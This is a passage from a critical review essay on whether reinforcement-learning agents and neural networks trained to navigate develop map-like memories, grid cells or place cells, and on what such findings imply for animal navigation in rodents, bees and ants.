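| Time since the last visit | −0.598 | Recently visited patches |
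| Cows seen there | 0.531 | Patches with more cows |
| Error in the agent's predicted position there | 0.095 | Patches where it had misjudged its position |
| Encounters with predators | −0.093 | Safer patches |
| How often it ate there | −0.080 | Patches it had eaten from less |
| Time spent there | −0.064 | Patches where it had stayed briefly |
| How often it drank there | 0.007 | None |

(For time spent, a caption in the paper gives the opposite preference, for longer stays.)

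Only the top two properties matter much. The standard errors are nearly equal, which suggests that the group put all the properties on a common scale. If so, an increase of one standard deviation in cows seen multiplies the odds of a choice by $e^{0.531} \approx 1.7$, and the same increase in time since the last visit multiplies them by about 0.55. None of the other properties changes the odds by more than about 10%. The full model explains a modest part of the choices, with a pseudo-R² of 0.12 (0 would mean the properties had no predictive value).

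Simmons-Edler and colleagues conclude that the agents weigh several remembered facts about each patch. But the regression leaves out the distance to the patch, although the paper lists proximity among the agents' reasons. A patch the agent visited recently is usually close by. An agent that wandered at random and ate whatever it met would also eat mostly at nearby patches with many cows, so the two large coefficients could arise without memory. Adding distance to the regression, and also running it on a random walker's paths, would show how much is left for memory to explain.

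The group is more cautious about what behaviour can show in an article for Harvard's Kempner Institute, also titled *Deep RL Needs Deep Behavior Analysis* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and Rajan, 2026). They write that an agent walking towards food could be planning its route, deciding from memory at each step, or following a simple heuristic. They consider these very difficult to tell apart from behaviour alone, so they also decoded the hidden state.

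### Where the agent has been and where it will go

In the ForageWorld study, Simmons-Edler and colleagues trained linear decoders to predict the agent's past and future positions from its present hidden state. They used the first three-quarters of each episode for training and the last quarter for testing. The decoders did better than chance up to 50 to 100 steps in both directions. The researchers take the results as evidence of long memory and implicit planning. The 2026 article says the agent predicts its future position "with high accuracy", but the ForageWorld paper claims only that the decoders beat chance.

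The group set the chance level at the agent's average displacement over the same number of steps, which is roughly the error of always guessing the present position. As with the blind agent's past positions, a decoder can beat this chance level without reading any memory by guessing a point nearer to the start. Here that guess also works for future positions, because the agent often returns to the centre of the arena.

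We can estimate how much this helps. Suppose that the agent's positions are spread around the centre with standard deviation $\sigma$ in each direction, and that positions $k$ steps apart have a correlation of $\rho$. Guessing the present position $p_t$ gives a mean squared error of $2(1-\rho)\sigma^2$. The best linear guess from the present position is $\rho\, p_t$, a point nearer to the centre, and its error is $(1-\rho^2)\sigma^2$. The ratio of the typical errors is

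$$\sqrt{\frac{1-\rho^2}{2(1-\rho)}} = \sqrt{\frac{1+\rho}{2}}.$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ the ratio is 0.87, so a decoder given only the agent's current position would do 13% better than chance. The formula is the same for the past and the future.

This may also explain why decoding of both past and future positions fell to chance when the group removed the auxiliary loss, which concerns only the present position. If the decoders relied mostly on information about the present position, both should fail together. That would be surprising if they had instead used a record of the path and a separate plan.

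Removing the loss also lowered the agents' performance in large arenas, but not in small ones. An agent that loses track of its position in a small arena will soon come across something it has seen before, but in a large one it can wander for a long time without finding food. Even without a decodable position, the agents explored and moved in much the same way as agents trained with the loss.

The auxiliary loss matters for the claim that spatial memory emerged by itself, because it trained the network to produce the position code that the decoders read. The paper nevertheless attributes the agents' planning-like behaviour purely to emergent dynamics. The group writes that its agents "do not yet use structured maps", and recommends trying networks modelled on the grid cells of mammals. None of the decoders tested for a map of the surroundings. The group also could not study in detail whether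 the agents steered by landmarks, because it could not log the exact positions of all the trees, rocks and lakes.

Position could also be decoded somewhat more accurately from networks that had 90% of their connections removed during training than from full networks, although the two performed about equally well. A difference in decoding accuracy between two agents may therefore reflect how neatly they store position rather than how much information about it they hold.

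### Tracking position without being told it

Reward alone can teach a recurrent network to track its position if the task is small enough. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, trained agents on a straight track 200 units long. The agent could only go or stop, and it earned its reward by stopping between 95 and 105. It received its speed at each step but never its position. In half of the trials, a cue signalled when it was in the reward zone.

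An agent without the cue could learn to stop after a fixed number of steps, which would require no sense of place. Hawes and Nolan ruled this out by changing the agents' speeds after training. Suppose an agent normally takes 50 steps to reach the middle of the zone, at position 100. If it were counting steps, it would stop at position 50 at half speed and at the far end of the track at double speed. The trained agents still stopped in the right place, so they must have been adding up their speed.

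Hawes and Nolan also found the two strongest patterns of activity across the network, which together followed the agent's location, and held them at fixed values. The agent never stopped when the values were those for a place far from the reward, and it stopped all along the track when they were those for the reward zone. The edit even outweighed the cue, since the agent responded to the cue only when the fixed values belonged to a place near the zone. General damage to the network can't explain these effects, because they depended on which location was written in. The experiment successfully edited a recurrent agent's spatial memory, although it changed the agent's estimate of its own position and not its memory of the surroundings.

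The agents stored location in a similar way in cued and uncued trials, so they kept track of it even when a cue made that unnecessary. The uncued trials may have forced the network to learn path integration, but testing this would require agents trained with the cue on every trial, and Hawes and Nolan report none.

These two strong patterns were not enough for accurate navigation. When Hawes and Nolan kept only the five strongest components of the network's connections, the agent still earned over 75% of its rewards at the speeds it had trained on. At half speed, it earned nothing in uncued trials, even with 128 of the 512 components. The weaker components correct errors in the position estimate, and an experimenter who looked only at the clearest pattern would miss them.

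In a second task, agents moved through a two-dimensional maze, and the two strongest patterns again varied with location. The maze never changed, so the agents could learn its layout in their weights, like the blind agents in a single building. During an episode, only their position in the familiar maze changed.

### When shortcuts are common or rare

Training can also vary how often an agent benefits from knowing more than one route. Liu and Borisyuk (2024), in *A Role of Environmental Complexity on Representation Learning in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained GRU agents in one fixed maze with the goal always in the same corner. In each episode, a shortcut was open with probability $p$ and otherwise blocked by a pink wall. Each agent trained with a single value of $p$.

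All of the agents soon learned the long way round. By the end of training, agents with $p = 0.1$ used an open shortcut about half the time, and those with $p$ of 0.3 or more almost always did. The difference could come from practice alone, because after the same number of steps, an agent with $p = 0.1$ has met roughly a third as many open shortcuts as one with $p = 0.3$. Comparing the two after they had met equal numbers of open shortcuts would show whether rarity itself changes what an agent learns.

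This is also not the kind of shortcut Tolman had in mind, because the agents had taken it during training and could see whether the pink wall was there.

Liu and Borisyuk measured how consistently each unit in the recurrent layer responded to particular places. These spatial responses developed early and stabilised before the agents had mastered the shortcut. They conclude that spatially consistent activity is necessary for basic navigation but not sufficient for advanced strategies. The claim that it is necessary is less well supported, because the same place in a fixed maze always offers much the same views, so even a network with no useful memory would respond to it fairly consistently. But if an agent can have well-developed spatial responses and still walk past an open shortcut, finding such responses in a trained agent is little evidence of how well it can plan.

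### A blind helper for a sighted agent

Bono, Antsfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Learning with a Mole*, tried to give a sighted agent a memory as useful as the one a blind agent needs. During training, as the sighted agent moves through a building, a helper with no camera repeatedly receives its memory. The helper has to make short trips using that memory, and training adjusts the memory to make those trips succeed. Because the helper cannot look for an opening, the memory has to contain whatever the helper needs for planning.

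This resembles Wijmans and colleagues' transplant, except that their second agent could not influence what the first one stored. In *Learning with a Mole*, the sighted agent's memory develops specifically for a blind reader. The experiment therefore can't show that maps emerge from navigation alone, but it suggests a way to make an agent remember the layout even when a good camera makes that memory unnecessary. Bono and colleagues report that the resulting memory supports navigation, not scene reconstruction, and that it improved a real robot's performance in an office building.

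### Random walks and shortest paths

The sharpest contrast between training conditions comes from transformers, which are not recurrent. In *Cognitive Maps in Language Models*, Baumgartner, Burgess and colleagues (2025) trained versions of GPT-2, a small language model, on text describing movements in a 4-by-4 grid of places. Each place has a random two-letter name, and every example uses new names, so the model has to work out the layout from the text it is given.

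One model, called the foraging model, learned to predict the next step in 120-step random walks. Another read a walk that visited each of 16 places exactly once and learned to write the shortest path between two of them. The foraging model developed a coordinate system. By the eighth of its 12 layers, a linear decoder could read a place's coordinates with an R² of about 0.93.

Baumgartner and colleagues tested whether the model used these coordinates by deleting its internal record of all past directions ("north", "east" and so on) at one layer at a time, then having it complete a loop. For loops of four to twelve steps, deleting the directions in the early layers reduced its accuracy almost to zero. Deleting them from the eighth layer onwards had no effect, because the model had already turned them into positions. In the shortest-path model, accuracy recovered only gradually as the deletion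 moved to later layers, which suggests that this model kept using the directions throughout.

The shortest-path model also generalized poorly. It solved every problem of the type it had trained on, but only 3.6% of problems that involved crossing a 5 by 5 grid from edge to edge, and none when the walk it read differed in length from those in training. The foraging model predicted 98.3% of steps correctly on 5 by 5 grids.

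Baumgartner and colleagues attribute the contrast to exploratory versus goal-directed training, but the models also differed in other ways. During training, the foraging model was graded on every step of a 120-step walk, while the shortest-path model was graded only on its answer, which averages four places. The shortest-path model went through its examples 12 times and the foraging model only twice, but the foraging model still had about five times as many graded steps. Its training walks were also much longer.

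The group also trained a third model, which separates some of these factors. They continued training the shortest-path model with random walks of 10 to 50 steps as input, but kept the task of finding the shortest path. The new model handled walks of different lengths and did better on larger grids, but it still depended on the directions in every layer. So exploratory text alone was not enough to produce the coordinate system, at least in a model that had already learned another method. A model trained from scratch on random walks and shortest paths would be a better test.

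It is doubtful how much of this applies to an LSTM or GRU. A transformer can look back at every word it has read, so it can consult the directions when it needs them. A recurrent network can't do this, so it has to combine each movement with its hidden state as it happens, however it was trained.

### Do maps appear when simpler solutions fail?

Wijmans and colleagues conjectured that a network learns to build maps only if the task has no "trivial" solution. Their single-building experiment fits this well. The agent could succeed by memorising the building, and it did so without developing the wall-following it would have needed to explore an unknown house. The experiment doesn't show directly that the hidden state lacked a map, because the group ran its map decoder only on agents trained in many buildings.

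The foraging transformer fits the conjecture in a different way. After reading only two or three steps, it predicted the next one perfectly and strongly tended to reverse its last move, which is always a legal step. Its accuracy fell to 71% at around 11 steps, then rose above 96% beyond 30 as that tendency disappeared. So a single trained model seems to switch from a heuristic to something more like a map when it has enough information to support one. This comparison is unusually well controlled because only the length of the text changes. But it concerns which of two learned methods a network uses, while the conjecture is about which methods training produces.

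The comparison between blind and sighted agents that prompted the conjecture is much less well controlled, because the agents also differed in their networks and in the buildings where they trained.

ForageWorld counts against a strong version of the conjecture. In a large arena, agents without the auxiliary loss would have earned more reward by tracking their position, but they didn't develop a position code that the decoders could read, and they did worse. The LSTM robot that Magnus and colleagues trained in random mazes also failed to learn the layout, despite a penalty for getting the walls wrong. Even on the straight track, where only path integration could solve the uncued trials reliably, about half of the networks that Hawes and Nolan trained learned the task well enough to keep for analysis.

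Removing the easy solutions may therefore be necessary, but it isn't sufficient. Training also has to reach the harder solution through small weight changes that each improve performance. GPS+Compass gave the blind agent its exact position at every step, so the agent could start to benefit from remembering places without first learning path integration.

The conjecture can also explain either decoding result after the fact: a map was found because simpler solutions failed, or was not found because a simpler solution existed. To avoid this, researchers would have to measure, before decoding, how well an agent can navigate without a long memory. Wijmans and colleagues used a suitable method on the blind agent, limiting its memory to a fixed number of recent steps, but did not apply it to the sighted agent. If a sighted agent that remembered only its last 20 steps still found near-perfect routes,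 the conjecture would predict no map. If it often failed, a map would have been worth learning, and the apparent lack of one would need another explanation.

ForageWorld allows a similar test because Simmons-Edler and colleagues also trained agents that could see only the squares in front of them, which should make memory more valuable. They report that these agents began to explore far from their starting point earlier in training, but they don't report whether the agents' hidden states contained more about the squares they could no longer see.

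## What do these agents show about maps in animals?

Wijmans and colleagues argue that mapping may be a "natural solution" to navigation for animals and machines alike, because their blind agents build maps as animals do, even though the two share no ancestor. They borrow this reasoning from the study of convergent evolution, in which separate lineages evolve similar structures, as vertebrates and jellyfish did with eyes. Biologists often take such cases as a sign that the structure is a good response to a problem both lineages faced.

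The argument works only if agents and animals arrived at maps independently and have maps in the same sense. Nothing in the agents' design or reward favours a map. But the researchers gave the agents an error-free position sensor, while animals have to estimate their position from imperfect senses, which is a hard part of the problem. The agents also trained only in buildings, and the researchers say it is unclear whether the results would hold for a drone flying through a large forest.

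Convergence is more convincing when many lineages show it. The group trained several blind agents, but they all had the same design, sensor and reward, so they are more like several animals of one species than several species. The group also offers its result as an account of how an animal could develop mapping without any inborn predisposition. However, training took about 2 billion steps, or 63 years at one step per second. No young animal has that long to learn, so training is closer to evolution and learning combined.

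It is also doubtful that "map" means the same thing for animals and agents. Wijmans and colleagues cite shortcuts by hamsters, wolves, chimpanzees and bats as evidence of maps in animals, but Bennett's objections apply to such evidence. The agents' memory may hold little more than a strip of clear ground along one route. Animals and agents may both be able to shorten a familiar trip without having the same kind of memory.

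The unclear result for sighted agents weakens the argument further, because most animals can see. If a camera makes a map unnecessary for an agent, good eyesight might do the same for an animal. But animals have more reason to remember a place, since they may live there for years. The experiments therefore support the narrower claim that a map-like memory can arise in a navigator that knows its position but cannot see its surroundings. Blind mole rats, which inspired the agents' design, are the animals most like such a navigator. They track their position by path integration and use the Earth's magnetic field as a compass.

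### Place cells and grid cells

Neuroscientists can also compare the inner activity of agents and animals. The best-known neurons for this comparison are place cells and grid cells. A place cell fires mainly when the animal is in one or a few spots. Pettersen, Schøyen and colleagues explain in *Learning place cells and remapping by decoding the cognitive map* that these cells can change where they fire when the animal moves to another room, a change called remapping.

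A grid cell fires at many spots, which form a regular triangular lattice across the floor. Grid cells come in groups called modules, and all the cells in a module have the same lattice, shifted by a different amount for each cell. One grid cell cannot show where the animal is because it fires in so many places, but several modules together can.

A corridor marked off in steps shows how this works. Suppose one module has three cells that take turns firing, and another has four. At position $x$, the active cells are

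$$(x \bmod 3,\ x \bmod 4),$$

where "mod" means the remainder after division. At position 5 the active pair is (2, 1). One step forward moves each module on by one cell, to (0, 2), which is the code for position 6. The pairs repeat only after 12 steps, so seven cells can distinguish 12 positions, whereas place cells with one spot each would need 12. The rule for updating the code is also the same everywhere in the corridor.

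Dorrell and Whittington (2026), in *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?*, conclude from two decades of research that grid cells serve path integration. In one experiment they cite as evidence, removing a receptor in mice disrupted grid cells but left other spatial cells intact, and the mice became worse at path integration.

An animal can track its position without remembering the layout around it. Grid cells could supply the coordinates for a map, but they would fire in much the same way whether or not the animal remembered where the walls were.

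### Do networks develop grid cells by themselves?

In 2018, two groups reported grid-like units in artificial networks. Cueva and Wei, in *Emergence of grid-like representations by training recurrent neural networks*, trained recurrent networks to turn a series of movements into coordinates. Some units became active in a grid pattern, though often a square one, and others in parallel bands. Andrea Banino and colleagues trained a larger system and found somewhat grid-like units in a layer with dropout, a technique that switches off units at random during training. They also trained an agent that used this representation to navigate.

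In *A unified theory for the computational and mechanistic origins of grid cells*, Sorscher, Mel and colleagues then reported hexagonal grids in networks whose units could not have negative activity, and proposed a mathematical theory of why the grids form. These results seemed to be a strong case of convergence, because networks trained to track their position had developed the same unusual pattern as the brain.

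Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete challenged this in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* (2022). They trained more than 11,000 networks to track a simulated walker in a square arena with 2.2 m sides. They counted a network as having learned the task if its position error was below 10 cm, and as possibly having grid cells if even one unit scored above a threshold for grid-like activity. Most networks learned to track position, but few developed grids.

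The decisive factor was the form in which the network had to report its position. In some networks, each output unit had a preferred spot and had to respond according to the walker's distance $r$ from it. One such target is a difference of two bell curves:

$$P(r) = \alpha_E\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma_E^2} - \alpha_I\, e^{-r^2/2\sigma_I^2}.$$

Here $\alpha_E$ and $\alpha_I$ set the heights of the curves, and $\sigma_E$ and $\sigma_I$ set their widths. If the second curve is wider and has a suitable height, the result is a peak surrounded by a dip. Unlike a single bell curve, this shape favours a particular spacing, which can push the hidden units towards a repeating pattern.

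| Form of the output | Grid-like units |
|---|---|
| Coordinates, or distance and direction | None |
| Single bell curve | None |
| Peak with a dip, in one particular form | Yes, with suitable settings |
| The same form, with varied widths and several preferred spots per unit | None |

The last row matters most for biology because real place cells vary in this way. Networks with these more realistic outputs still tracked position accurately. The target width also set the grid spacing, so the networks did not predict the spacing in the brain. Nearly all networks with grids had only one module, whereas animals have several.

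Schaeffer and colleagues also found that earlier papers described a difference of bell curves with equal heights, while the code used a slightly different function. The published formula produced no grids. They then tried 1,086 training runs with other heights within the range that Sorscher's theory allowed. Only one run matched the grids from the code's function, and two repeats with different random starting values did not. These runs tested only one family of targets, so they don't show how often networks in general develop grids.

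Sorscher, Mel and colleagues replied in *When and why grid cells appear or not in trained path integrators* that their theory predicts the failures. They say grids appear robustly under the conditions the theory specifies and fail to appear elsewhere. Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues answered in *Disentangling Fact from Grid Cell Fiction in Trained Deep Path Integrators* (2023) that networks almost never develop grids unless researchers insert them by means unrelated to path integration. A companion paper, *Testing Assumptions Underlying a Unified Theory for the Origin of Grid Cells* (2023), suggests that grid cells in brains probably have a different origin from those in trained networks.

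Both sides agree that training for path integration alone is not enough and that the choice of output matters. They disagree about whether the necessary conditions reveal something about the brain or build the answer into the network. Dorrell and Whittington do not think sensitivity to settings is fatal, because the brain could use those settings. They are more concerned that hippocampal place cells fit a single bell curve better than a peak with a dip.

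Even so, they conclude in their 2026 review that networks robustly learn grid cells when training combines path integration, an accurate code for position and biological limits such as low, non-negative activity. Schaeffer's own group later obtained several grid-cell modules by adding suitable training objectives. It remains unclear exactly which conditions are necessary.

Similar patterns can also come from different mechanisms. In the leading model of grid cells in the brain, each grid cell excites cells that respond to both place and a direction of movement. Those cells then excite the grid cell whose lattice lies one step further in that direction. Measured connections in animals fit this model. Standard recurrent networks, however, seem to rely on units with striped patterns to track position, and can still do so without their grid-like units.

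A network can also track its position without grid-like units. Pettersen and colleagues trained one on this task in six environments. Its output units behaved like place cells, including remapping, and its recurrent units responded mostly near boundaries, but none of its units were grid-like. The same task can evidently have several solutions, so knowing that an animal performs it does not show which one the animal uses.

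### Why a tuned unit is weak evidence for a map

A unit that is active only in certain places may have nothing to do with navigation. Neuroscientists often measure how closely a unit's activity depends on location by its spatial information,

$$I = \sum_x p(x)\, \frac{r(x)}{\bar r} \log_2 \frac{r(x)}{\bar r},$$

where $p(x)$ is the share of time spent at place $x$, $r(x)$ is the unit's activity there and $\bar r$ is its average activity. Suppose a room has 16 equal areas, and a walker who always faces north can see a poster from only one of them. A unit that detects the poster is active only there, at 16 times its average, so it scores $\log_2 16 = 4$ bits. It looks like an excellent place cell, yet it stores nothing and would respond in the same way to the poster in another building.

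Xiaoliang Luo, Robert Mok and Bradley Love showed views of a virtual room to networks built to recognise objects. Many units met the usual criteria for place cells, even in untrained networks. A decoder could still work out the viewer's location after the researchers excluded those units. The place-like units therefore did not result from navigation and were not necessary for finding the location. *Grid Cells Are Ubiquitous in Neural Networks* (2020) makes a related claim about grid cells, using models that include an image classifier and a navigation network without memory.

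Networks with memory can also develop place-like units without a navigation task. *Time Makes Space* (2024) describes a network that learned to encode a continuous stream of sensory experience. In a typical case, about 10% of its hidden units were active, and about 80% of those had a spatial information score above 5, compared with 0.29 for the inputs. Smooth movement through a room may be enough to produce such units, because neighbouring places are experienced close together in time and provide similar sensory input.

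A lack of place-like units is equally hard to interpret. In *Emergence of Spatial Representation in an Actor-Critic Agent with Hippocampus-Inspired Sequence Generator*, the LSTM agent learned to navigate, but its units responded across wide areas, unlike typical place cells. *Training recurrent networks to generate hypotheses* (2016) reports that a few units in its networks depended strongly on location and many only weakly, and does not settle what many of the weak ones do. Such units could together carry information about a layout even if no single unit looked spatial. Wijmans and colleagues did not check whether their agents have grid-like units, and checking would reveal little about whether the agents have maps.

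Some recent work shows this caution. *Exploratory Experience Shapes the Geometry of Predictive Representations* (2026) found that a model trained on the movements of real mice contained units that respond to regions of a maze and to particular paths. It presents these units as examples of what predictive learning can produce, not as direct equivalents of neurons.

### Can ants and bees do without a map?

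Insects are an important test of the convergence argument because they are only distantly related to mammals and have very small brains. Finding maps in insects too would strengthen the case that mapping is a natural solution to navigation, but if they navigate well without maps, mapping is only one of several solutions.

Desert ants wander while searching for food but return to the nest by a nearly straight path. Holk Cruse and Rüdiger Wehner argued in 2011 that such insects don't need a cognitive map. In their model, an insect stores memories of landmarks and separate vectors from the nest to its food sites, but never combines them into a map.

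This kind of memory can even produce new shortcuts. Suppose one site lies at (30, 40) and another at (60, 0), in metres from the nest. An ant at the first site that can subtract vectors gets

$$(60, 0) - (30, 40) = (30, -40),$$

a straight path of 50 m that it may never have taken.

James Cheeseman and colleagues claimed in 2014 that honeybees use a map. They anaesthetised bees, which shifted the bees' internal clocks and made them misjudge directions from the sun. When released away from the hive, the bees first flew the wrong way, but then got home as quickly and accurately as bees with normal clocks. Directions stored relative to the sun would have misled them, so Cheeseman's group concluded that they had used a map.

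Allen Cheung and twelve colleagues replied the same year that there was still no convincing evidence that bees use a map. They found it odd to assume that the landscape could show a bee where it was but not which way to fly. A bee that recognises familiar views might follow them home without a map. Cheeseman's group maintained that a map was still the best explanation. Wijmans and colleagues still described the question as controversial in their 2023 study.

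### Controls that animals cannot provide

Experimenters can easily remove an agent's view of the landscape while leaving its sense of position intact, which is hard to do with a bee. Blind agents cannot navigate by familiar views, the explanation Cheung's group proposed for the bees. They show that a network without spatial components can learn to store useful information about a route by tracking its own movement. They don't show that bees do this, since bees can follow views.

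A 2025 study of rats makes fuller use of such controls. In *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, Pedamonti, Mohinta and colleagues compared agents with eight rats in a maze with two starts and two arms at a junction. Under one rule, the reward stayed in the same place in the room, so the correct turn depended on the start. Under the other, the correct turn was always the same. The agents' networks were modelled on the hippocampus, with a GRU in place of an area whose neurons are heavily interconnected.

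The group varied how much of the maze the agents could see and removed the recurrent connections from some of them. With a limited view, only the recurrent agents learned both rules. The others tended to turn right every time, which was correct in three of the four combinations of rule and start. With a full view, both kinds of agent succeeded. However, agents trained with a full view did not reproduce the observations in rats, whereas recurrent agents trained with a limited view matched them well.

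This is good evidence that recurrence helps when an animal cannot see everything it needs. It is much weaker evidence for a map, because an agent only has to remember a cue it saw near the start until it reaches the junction. The agents also received a simplified top-down view of their surroundings, so they did not have to work out the spatial layout from what a rat would see.

A good match with recordings can also mislead. Schaeffer and colleagues discuss path-integrating networks that predicted activity in mice's entorhinal cortex, where grid cells occur, nearly as well as recordings from other mice did. Yet their own results suggest that these networks develop few realistic grid cells. They found that networks with more varied activity tended to predict better, perhaps because the statistical fit had more patterns to combine. They present this finding as preliminary, and Pedamonti's group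 used a different method. Still, a match is more convincing when rival networks fail the same test.

We learn more about animals from models that predict something nobody has yet measured. Hand-designed models of grid cells predicted that pairs of cells would keep their relationship to each other across environments and behavioural states, and later recordings confirmed this. If animal memory works like that of the blind agents, an animal that has searched a dark maze for a single goal should remember the dead ends less well than the successful route. An experimenter could test this prediction by moving the goal into one of the dead ends and giving the animal a cue to the new location. If the animal went there directly, its memory would contain more of the maze than the agents' memory appears to.
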